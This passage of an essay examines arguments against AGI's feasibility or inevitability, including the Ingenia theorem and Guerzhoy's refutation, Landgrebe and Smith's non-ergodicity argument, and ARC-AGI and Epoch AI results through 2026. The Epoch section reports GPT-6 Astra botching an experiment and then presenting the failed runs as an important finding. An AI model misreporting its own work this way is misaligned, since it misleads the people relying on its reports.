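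The paper also claims that existing systems miss even Ingenia's low bar, which is very hard to believe. Almost every possible string of 100 characters is gibberish, so a program that replied to messages at random would practically never write something a person might write. A chatbot that gave one sensible reply in a thousand would already beat chance by a wide margin, and today's chatbots do far better than that. The theorem is about what happens as n grows, so success at one size does not contradict it, but for the same reason it cannot show that today's systems fail at that size.

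Proponents of the intractability argument also say that systems which seem human-like have not been tested critically enough. In 2024 they could point to several cases in which stricter tests had weakened a claim of human-like ability. But if every success is taken as a sign of a weak test, no result could ever count against their theory.

The theorem is also narrower than the word "AGI" suggests. It covers an engineer who learns from samples of behaviour, so it does not apply to someone who scans a brain and copies its structure. In the theorem, success means producing behaviour that a person might display, whereas most definitions of AGI require doing tasks at least as well as people do. A machine that played chess better than any human, in a style no human has, would fail Ingenia's task.

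### Guerzhoy's refutation

The most serious problem is how the proof treats the data. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the letter D stands for two different things. Where the original paper introduces AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it is any distribution that a program can sample from efficiently. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original paper, published Guerzhoy's critique in 2026.

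Suppose first that D means human behaviour. Ingenia's method then only has to work on data from people. The reduction gives it data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which might come from a cipher, and the method isn't guaranteed to work on such data. It could fail there and still learn well from people, so there is no contradiction and the proof fails.

The proof works if D can instead be any distribution that a program can sample from efficiently, but it then shows only that no fast method can learn every such distribution, even if a small program could predict each one perfectly. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are not learnable. Under this definition, the theorem is about learning in general rather than human behaviour, so the name "AI-by-Learning" is misleading.

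Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and test image classifiers. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet a neural network did it well in 2012. To address the objection that the network succeeded by luck, Guerzhoy adds a plainly easy task: deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program only has to average the pixels and compare the result with 128. The proof would imply that learning this is intractable too, so it cannot establish that learning human-like behaviour is intractable.

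Guerzhoy also rejects the claim that Ingenia's ideal conditions give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data make the task easier, but replacing human behaviour with an arbitrary distribution may make it much harder, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

### Worst cases and inductive bias

NP-hardness describes a problem's worst case, so restricted versions of the problem can still be easy. Guerzhoy illustrates this with satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no choices can meet a list of conditions. For example, a host choosing guests might have rules such as "invite Ann or Bea" and "leave out Bea or Carl". If every rule has two parts, rejecting one part forces the other, so a program can follow the forced choices and finish quickly. If rules have three parts, rejecting one still leaves a choice, and the number of combinations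 can keep doubling. The two-part version is easy even though SAT in general is NP-hard. In the same way, the intractability of learning in general does not show that learning human behaviour is intractable.

Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that AI and other advances in computing have brought most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while ciphers remain unbreakable. We would expect this if many everyday problems have structure that a program can exploit, since a good cipher is designed to have none.

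A learner exploits structure through its inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. Suppose three switches control a lamp and a learner has seen the result of four of the eight possible settings. Sixteen rules fit what it has seen. For any unseen setting, the lamp is on under eight of these rules and off under the other eight, so a learner with no preference among rules can only guess.

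Now suppose the learner assumes that a single switch controls the lamp. Only six rules remain, because any of the three switches could control it, and the lamp could come on when that switch is up or when it is down. A few observations can eliminate five of the six rules. With 30 switches there are more than a billion settings but only 60 such rules, and a dozen random observations will nearly always identify the right one. The same learner fails completely if the lamp comes on whenever an odd number of switches is up. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no bias suits every lamp, but a learner only needs one that suits the lamp it is given.

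The convolutional neural network that succeeded on ImageNet had a bias suited to photographs. It applied the same small detectors across the whole picture, so what it learned about an ear in one corner also helped it recognise an ear in another. Human behaviour also has plenty of structure. Guerzhoy's example is chess, where the rules exclude most conceivable moves before a learner considers what a particular player would do.

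None of this proves that human behaviour is learnable. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find a good inductive bias for AGI, and says only that nobody has proved that finding one is impossible. Progress in language models since 2024 suggests that current methods suit at least large parts of human behaviour, but whether they suit all of it remains an empirical question.

### Can the proof be repaired?

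The argument might be repaired by showing that human behaviour includes parts that no method can learn. For example, people can encrypt a message through long calculations with pen and paper, and nobody can predict the encrypted message without the secret key. Guerzhoy doubts that this would help. The task may become easy if the training data include the steps on the paper, and it is no longer a natural task if they are left out. Failing at it would also hardly make a machine less human-like, since another person could not predict the message either.

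Another possibility is to show that human behaviour is so varied that it is practically arbitrary. That would be a remarkable result, but it would require an exact mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has.

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed that the proof uses only distributions from which a program can sample in polynomial time, not completely arbitrary ones. This restriction does not help much, because it still allows ciphers and strings of symbols that no person would ever produce. Van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem in their later article without citing Guerzhoy. They concede in a footnote that AI may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", though not across all domains. This would explain the success on ImageNet. But the proof contains no premise about the range of tasks the data cover, so they would need a different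 theorem to rule out broad success while allowing narrow success.

### Evolution and childhood

Some process must have produced human minds, but van Rooij and colleagues surprisingly do not discuss evolution or child development in their main argument. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that a physical process on Earth produced organisms that use language, so if producing them is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such a coincidence.

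The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, which Guerzhoy's own critique suggests. Evolution may have faced an easy case of a problem that is hard in general, in which case its success would require neither P = NP nor a miracle. Chalmers concedes that luck could also explain evolution's success.

Luck is a much worse explanation for how children learn, because billions of them have done it. A child sees a limited, messy sample of what other people do and grows into an adult who behaves like a person. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so 20 years of this take roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which is tiny by the standards of AI training. Children don't start from nothing, as a defender of the theorem can point out, because evolution has prepared their brains for the task. That preparation is an inductive bias, and engineers may never find one as good. Still, children show that a learner with a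 suitable bias can acquire human behaviour without using up the planet's resources.

### Does "inevitable" require a known procedure?

Van Rooij and colleagues also challenge the claim that AGI is inevitable. They describe the attempt to build AGI as a search through a space of possibilities. They argue that anyone who says this search is bound to succeed in practice must prove that a tractable procedure for it can exist and that they have one. They then cite the Ingenia theorem to show that nobody can provide such a proof. That last step fails because the theorem does, but the demand for proof does not depend on the theorem.

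The demand is too strict. The sun's death is inevitable, even though nobody has a mathematical proof of it. An outcome can also be practically certain when nobody has a procedure for producing it. A greenhouse next to a cricket pitch will eventually lose a pane, even though no batsman knows how to hit one on purpose. Tractability also describes how the computation a problem requires grows with the problem's size, but researchers have to find AGI only once, so a method that scales terribly would be good enough if it could finish that one search.

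The demand is partly right, though. We can be confident about the greenhouse because we know roughly how often balls fly towards it and how easily glass breaks. Nobody knows nearly as well how often research programmes like the current one end in AGI. People who call AGI inevitable should give some reason to think that the search will succeed with the time and resources available, and a list of past successes on other tasks is not enough. Guerzhoy rejects the theorem but agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

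The theorem also remains useful because it implies that, if the usual conjectures about NP are true, some patterns that a small program could produce perfectly would take an infeasible amount of data or computing power to learn. This counters one argument for inevitability, that because the brain is a kind of computer, a machine with enough data and computing power must be able to learn whatever the brain does. Whether human behaviour is one of these patterns depends on how well its structure matches the methods that engineers have or can invent.

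## The claim that human intelligence cannot be modelled

Unlike Chalmers, the philosopher Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, think that AGI is impossible even though they accept that the brain is entirely physical. They argue that AGI would need a mathematical model that nobody can ever obtain. If they are right, more chips, data and money will not help.

### The argument from complex systems

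Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue as follows:

1. An AGI must be at least as intelligent as a person.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

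They conclude that AGI is impossible in the same way as a perpetual motion machine. They also say that no machine will ever match the general intelligence of a crow.

*Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) lists seven features that Landgrebe and Smith attribute to complex systems. For example, energy from outside keeps such systems from settling down, their parts and boundaries change, and they are chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. A clock with a thousand parts is complicated but not complex in this sense, since a clockmaker can predict what it will do. Organisms have all seven features. People also live among complex systems, such as markets and the weather, so an AGI would have to act in a world that nobody can model fully either.

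### Ergodicity and the losing gamble

Landgrebe and Smith's October 2026 paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, relies mainly on one of the seven features, non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞

Here X(t) is some quantity at time t, the left side is its average over a single run of length T, and E[X] is its average over all possible runs.

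Tossing a fair coin is ergodic. One person who tosses it 10,000 times gets heads about half the time, and so do 10,000 people who toss it once each. The process is non-ergodic if each person instead picks at random between two trick coins, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, and keeps tossing the one they picked. Across many people, about half of all tosses are heads, but each person sees only heads or only tails.

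Landgrebe and Smith use a less obvious example from Ole Peters's work on economics. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is equally likely to be multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, which suggests growth of 5 percent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original stake, which is equivalent to losing about 5 percent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

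If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but the typical player has 52 cents. A few enormous winners account for the difference. After 1,000 rounds only about one player in 7,000 is ahead.

Landgrebe and Smith think that machine learning falls into a similar trap. Developers train a model f by reducing its average error on n examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

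Each xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the correct output, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. A low average error reliably predicts later performance only if later examples come from the same data distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution in use always differs from the training distribution. If they are right, even excellent test results don't guarantee that a model will perform well later.

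A model has no such guarantee when the distribution changes, but a non-ergodic process need not change its distribution and can be very easy to predict. With the trick coins, a single toss reveals how every later toss will land. The gamble is also non-ergodic, but a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. A fair coin is ergodic, yet nobody can predict its next toss.

Landgrebe and Smith concede that the gamble is simpler than real complex systems, which they think lack recurrent patterns. A lack of patterns would make learning hopeless, but a non-ergodic system can still have recurrent patterns, and human life has plenty of them, such as grammar and mealtimes.

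The lack of a guarantee also does not mean failure. Nobody can guarantee that someone who learned to drive in Leeds will manage to drive in Lisbon, but most such drivers do.

### Two objections from mathematics and physics

One objection to Landgrebe and Smith appeals to the universal approximation theorem. A neural network with a single, large enough layer of units between its input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs. So if intelligent behaviour is a continuous function from situations to actions, some network can closely approximate it over such a range.

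Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. They add that the theorem applies to a fixed function over a fixed range, whereas real environments keep changing, and there may be no stable function to approximate. The first reply alone defeats the objection. Van Rooij and colleagues relied on the same distinction, between a program existing and there being a feasible way to find it, when they presented the Ingenia theorem.

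Another objection relies on David Deutsch's 1985 principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch meant a quantum computer, because an ordinary one cannot simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended. If the brain is a finite physical system, the principle implies that a computer can simulate it.

Landgrebe and Smith point out that this principle is a conjecture. Even if it is true, a programmer would need the equations and the exact starting state of every particle in the brain, which nobody can measure. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks physics alone makes AGI feasible, but it matters only if building an AGI requires copying a brain particle by particle.

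They also say that a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment. This reply is much weaker, because ordinary people can't predict their environment in that sense either. A simulated person who responded to new events as sensibly as the original would already be an AGI.

### Rapaport's reply

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2024) rejects the premise that engineers must emulate the brain. AI researchers want a machine that can do what human intelligence does, and it may do so by different means. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

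This seems right. Developers of language models trained networks to predict text, without writing down equations for the brain, and the resulting models can converse, translate and write programs. Landgrebe and Smith describe such models as partial models of a complex system, but they have no general argument that a partial model must fall short of AGI.

Simon makes the related point that a computer model can simulate a realistic hurricane even though nobody can predict weeks in advance which houses a hurricane will hit. Similarly, chaos in the brain might make a particular person's decisions unpredictable without preventing a machine from deciding as well as people do.

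Rapaport also accuses Landgrebe and Smith of demanding perfection. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need a mathematical proof of safety if it causes fewer serious accidents than human drivers. The accusation is slightly unfair, because their book defines a model as adequate if its errors don't matter for its purpose. But this definition makes their conclusion harder to prove, because they have to show that every possible approximation, including those nobody has thought of yet, has errors that matter.

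Landgrebe and Smith's book doesn't show that human intelligence cannot be modelled. It surveys existing methods, explains why each fails, and argues that a successful one would require a greater advance than the invention of calculus. It also cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that no such advance will come. Rapaport replies that the failure of known methods does not rule out unknown ones, and that people who lived before calculus could not have imagined it either. When Landgrebe and Smith call AGI mathematically impossible, they compare it to the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do that, but Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof about AGI.

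J.R. Lucas and Roger Penrose based their argument on a theorem by Kurt Gödel. Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, there is a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". The system cannot prove it, so the sentence is true. Lucas and Penrose argued that people can see that it is true, so the human mind cannot be any such system, and therefore cannot be a computer program. The standard reply is that people know only that if the system is consistent, the sentence is true, and the system can prove that too. To know that the sentence itself is true, people would have to know that the system is consistent. Nobody has shown that they could know this about a program complicated enough to match a human mind, and human beliefs are often inconsistent anyway.

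### How people manage in a changing world

People learn from a limited past and act in a future that differs from it, so Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why people succeed where they say machines must fail. They say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence, which names it without explaining it. If people succeed because the world has regularities that a brain can use, a machine might use them too. If brains succeed by some physical process that no computer can imitate, Landgrebe and Smith need to identify it. They emphasise that the brain is itself a complex system, but as Simon remarks, a hurricane is also a complex system, and that does not help it survive.

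Simon also doubts that people cope with complex systems as well as the argument suggests. They lose their savings on the stock market and accidentally offend their friends. They get by with rules of thumb that work most of the time, such as packing both an umbrella and suntan lotion when they cannot forecast next month's weather, and a computer can follow such rules too. If coping instead means handling complex systems as well as someone with an adequate model of them would, then people do not cope either.

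Machines can also use information that was not in their training data. A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its input changes, so a chatbot that receives this morning's news can answer questions about it. Its way of using facts has to be stable, but the facts themselves can change. A fixed set of weights can therefore handle some kinds of change, though this doesn't show that current models can adapt to everything people can, such as a new job over several months.

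### An earlier prediction about conversation

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, applied much the same reasoning to dialogue. They argued that an AGI must be able to converse as people do, and that no machine could, because conversation varies without limit and depends on things speakers leave unsaid. In their view, no amount of training data would be enough. They noted that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had answered only 4.1 percent of the questions in one test. They expected most people to quickly notice that something was wrong with a machine's conversation.

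In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

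*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) reports a test with no time limit, in which only one participant mistook the language model for a person. Chatting convincingly for five minutes is therefore weak evidence that a machine has mastered dialogue in general, which is the standard Landgrebe and Smith set. But it is good evidence against their argument that machines can't learn conversation because it is endlessly varied. Even a 100-word exchange has far more possible versions than any training set could contain, so if this variety made conversation unlearnable, machines should have failed in five-minute conversations too.

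### Contaminated benchmarks and new problems

Landgrebe and Smith explain the high scores of recent models differently in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are contaminated, meaning their questions or answers have leaked into the training data, so a model can score well through memorization.

Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models scored about 23 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a replacement designed to limit such memorization, while comparable models scored over 70 percent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new tasks were also longer and harder.

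OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith reasonably cite these flaws as evidence against the benchmark, but tests that reject correct solutions make a model look less capable than it is.

They admit that bad tests do not prove that machines lack an ability. But they predict that machines will fail on fresh material that developers cannot train on, because machines cannot cope with token sequences absent from their training data.

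*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) comes close to testing this directly. It collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web search, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem, and 46 without it. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the experts' own solutions contained errors and that Astra was right. Astra could not have got those answers from a leaked answer key, because the key was wrong.

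Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out leakage. The problems also extend known results by known methods, and the models had evidently memorised much of the physics literature. One problem required a calculation in four dimensions that a published paper had done in five. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Landgrebe and Smith would expect this kind of failure, but Astra adapted the calculation correctly, so not all models have this weakness.

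Chandra and colleagues list several famous open problems that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The problem is whether the standard equations for flowing fluids can break down within a finite time, even when the flow starts out smooth. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that they can, including a formal version that a computer can check step by step. The AI may have learned many of the ingredients from earlier mathematics, as any mathematician would, but it could not have memorised the proof, because no one had found one before.

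Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, and that they have always expected machines to do well in such settings. They make this point about the board game Go in their book. The reply is fair, since writing a proof is very different from calming a frightened child or running a company through a crisis, where the situation keeps changing and no program can check the answer. But mathematicians need new ideas as well as rules, and a machine that solves the Navier–Stokes problem is doing more than repeating its training data. Landgrebe and Smith may still be right about less orderly kinds of work, but non-ergodicity does not prove it.

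## Whether today's systems understand, and whether an idea is missing

Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, many AI researchers think AGI is possible, but they doubt that present methods will lead to it. They think those methods lack some idea that more chips, data and money won't provide. If they are right, scaling (improving AI by using more compute and data with broadly the same methods) will stall short of AGI until someone has that idea. The claim that AGI is inevitable would then depend on a discovery whose timing nobody can plan.

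### What might be missing

One candidate for the missing idea is the ability to keep learning after training. A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so nothing it processes in use changes the network. The notes that a product saves between conversations are a poor substitute for experience. Someone who reads an antiques dealer's notes from ten years of buying will still miss many of the fakes that the dealer would spot.

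François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, emphasises abstraction from few examples. According to his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, a trained network is a curve fitted to data. It can interpolate between examples it has seen ("local generalization") but fails on inputs far from them. People can handle new situations with little or no data, which the book calls "extreme generalization". To learn how to land a rocket on the moon, a network would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches, whereas people worked out the physics and needed only a few.

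The book argues that scaling cannot fix this, because a larger model is still fitting a curve to data. For a few months after ChatGPT's release, it would answer that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. The trick question in which both weigh one kilo is common online, and the model repeated the answer to that question.

People also learn from much less data than language models do. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words in 20 years. A training set of 10 trillion tokens is tens of thousands of times as large.

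Other researchers think the missing piece is a model of the physical world. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, is probably the best-known advocate of this view. Writers rarely explain what happens when a cup slides off a table, because their readers already know. A system that learned to predict such events, including the results of its own actions, could compare several plans before trying any of them. IBM's *Beyond big models* claims more broadly that language models lack a conceptual model of reality and therefore often struggle with unfamiliar problems.

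Supporters of embodiment go further and say that an intelligent system needs a body. A system that only watches can learn that two things tend to occur together, but one that can act can learn what causes what, by moving the first thing and seeing whether the second follows. A chapter on this idea in a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) says that common sense can come only from interaction with the world, but also says that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes. A program can experiment without one, for example by changing a line of code, running it and checking the error message to see what the change did.

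Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, thinks it is a mistake to look for a single missing ingredient. Drawing on AI research, anthropology, law and economics, Bakshi lists 23 requirements, such as a connection between symbols and the things they stand for. Bakshi argues that none of these reduces to another, so neither scaling nor any single advance can supply them all. This does not follow, because one method can supply several abilities that don't reduce to each other, as when training on text improved both translation and programming. Bakshi does, however, attach five predictions to the theory and specify what results would refute them, which few other proposals of this kind do.

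### The AAAI survey

Doubts about scaling were common among researchers in early 2025. In a survey of 475 people for AAAI's March 2025 report, 76 percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Of those surveyed, 67 percent worked or studied mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* is one of many headlines about this result. The question covered current approaches in general, not just language models. It also did not ask whether AGI will arrive, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still be sure that researchers will find a better approach within a few years.

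The sample has weaknesses too. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55 percent chose reasoning and 31 percent chose embodiment, so the 76 percent may represent far fewer than 475 people. Those who chose the AGI questions may also have had unusually strong views.

In the reasoning section, 61.8 percent of respondents estimated that symbolic techniques, which manipulate explicit rules and logical statements, would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. The best models now use many explicit rules, but they often write the rules themselves, which the respondents may not have expected.

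### The lack of a roadmap

In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason for doubt. They respond to a paper by Alan Chan and others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which predicts that AI will take over all AI research and development by 2028 and that superhuman AI will soon follow. Hattiangadi and colleagues object that the paper does not rigorously specify what progress this would require. AI advances through many kinds of improvement, in model and chip design, data supply and training environments, and any of these could become a bottleneck. Progress may also depend on conceptual breakthroughs, such as in cognitive science, that nobody has made yet.

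They conclude that nobody has a precise roadmap to AGI, because nobody knows how to achieve it: "If they did, they would have done so already." That argument is too hasty, since engineers can know how to build a bridge years before it opens. But the conclusion is probably true, and it is a serious problem for anyone who calls AGI inevitable, because someone who cannot list the remaining steps cannot be certain that people will complete them all.

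The lack of a roadmap is weak evidence that AGI is far away. Developers got from next-word prediction to systems that write working software without one. Hattiangadi and colleagues call the expectation that AGI is near baseless and later "highly uncertain", but uncertainty doesn't justify a probability close to zero. If five unsolved problems remain, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being solved within ten years, there is about a 33 percent chance that researchers will solve all five in that time. Someone who doesn't know how many problems remain, or how hard they are, should not be confident that AGI is near or that it is far away.

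They also ask why machines should be able to find a route to AGI if their makers cannot. One answer is that machines have already found things their makers could not, including the Navier–Stokes proof, although this does not show that they can invent AGI.

### How ARC-AGI scores moved

Chollet designed the first ARC test in 2019 to measure the ability that he thought deep learning lacked. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule, such as "fill every closed shape with red", turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help. ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025, keeps the grids but requires more steps of reasoning.

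ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with games. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games come without stated rules or goals, so a player has to explore each one to work out how to win. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public with no special puzzle experience and found that people could solve every game. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with the median person who completed the same level.

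| Test | Date | System | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
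| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 98% |

Chollet and colleagues reported o3's 3 percent when they described ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. By December, a system that the company Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54 percent, well ahead of any model on its own, according to ARC Prize's review of the year. Fable's 79 percent comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Mowshowitz also quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 in another November article, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

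The setup greatly affects scores because the adapted one preserves a model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent on the adapted setup with Sol's 7.8 percent on the standard one. On the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a remarkable increase over Sol. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent on the adapted setup, 34 points more than on the standard setup at maximum effort.

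OpenAI had noticed the same effect earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Much of what looked like an inability to reason was therefore forgetting. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapted setup arguably compares models with them more fairly. ARC Prize nevertheless believes an AGI should manage with the standard setup, which provides all the information a player needs.

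Astra's play is hard to reconcile with Chollet's *Deep Learning with Python*, which says that deep learning models cannot, on their own, create new programs for substantially new situations. On the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. This is very close to the book's idea of building an abstract model of a new situation.

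A defender of the book could reply that Astra is not just a larger GPT-4. Developers also trained newer models to reason at length before answering, and found ways to preserve that reasoning. This is a good reply. It implies that an idea was missing in 2023, when people hoped scaling alone would be enough, but also that researchers needed only about three years to find it.

ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence about some of the other proposed gaps. Participants tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, so the test cannot show whether a system would keep improving over months in a job. Its efficiency measure also counts only actions taken within a game, not the vast amount of text a model needed for training.

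### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a more demanding test (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The group gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results against a list of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

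In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that depend on judgement. Astra, for example, ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Although Fable had seen many examples of Epoch's graphics, it produced a crowded, hard-to-read chart.

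Newer models took the same test in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the contractor standard when analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

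A model that averages 82 percent can still produce useless work, because one bad mistake can ruin the whole piece. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has an 82 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 only about 2 percent of the time. At 97 percent per requirement, it would do so more than half the time. A model can therefore improve for years without being able to replace anyone, then quite suddenly become able to. This has already happened with basic chart-making, one of Epoch's tasks. Hong and colleagues removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates it.

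Freelance work shows a similar pattern. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or an animation, at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5 percent when the index first appeared to 15.8 percent with Claude Fable 5, which still failed on about five projects in six.

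None of this reveals a single missing idea. Poor judgement about which findings matter could come from a lack of experience on the job, which would support the case for continual learning. It could also come from how developers train models, since a program can check whether code runs much more easily than whether a research finding is interesting. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" AGI, if AGI is defined to include only intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick adds that its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors. They are presumably also harder to fix, because a developer has to identify a fault before training it away.

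### Do the models understand?

Doubts about missing ideas often come with the stronger claim that language models understand nothing and only sound as if they do. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested this by asking models to define a concept and then use it. The models nearly always defined the concept correctly, but they often failed to recognise or produce examples of it. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked whether the word rhymed, the model correctly answered that it did not.

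A person who can explain ABAB would rarely make that mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few good questions can show that a student has grasped a concept. If machines misunderstand in other ways, their answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence of understanding. The argument also applies to ARC, and it may help explain how GPT-6.2 Astra could get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 without doing any better than its predecessor at Epoch's work.

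Research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and want, has produced a similar disagreement. Bakshi describes a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues in which GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most standard tests, and a 2025 study by Street and colleagues in which GPT-4 beat adults at following six layers of thoughts about thoughts. But Shapira and colleagues found in 2024 that models did much worse when researchers reworded the problems or presented them in unfamiliar ways. Bakshi notes that these results don't contradict each other, because the favourable studies mostly did not test whether models still do well after such changes. A grasp of other minds that depends on the wording is not human-like, because people in ordinary life have to understand each other in situations that don't resemble psychology tests.

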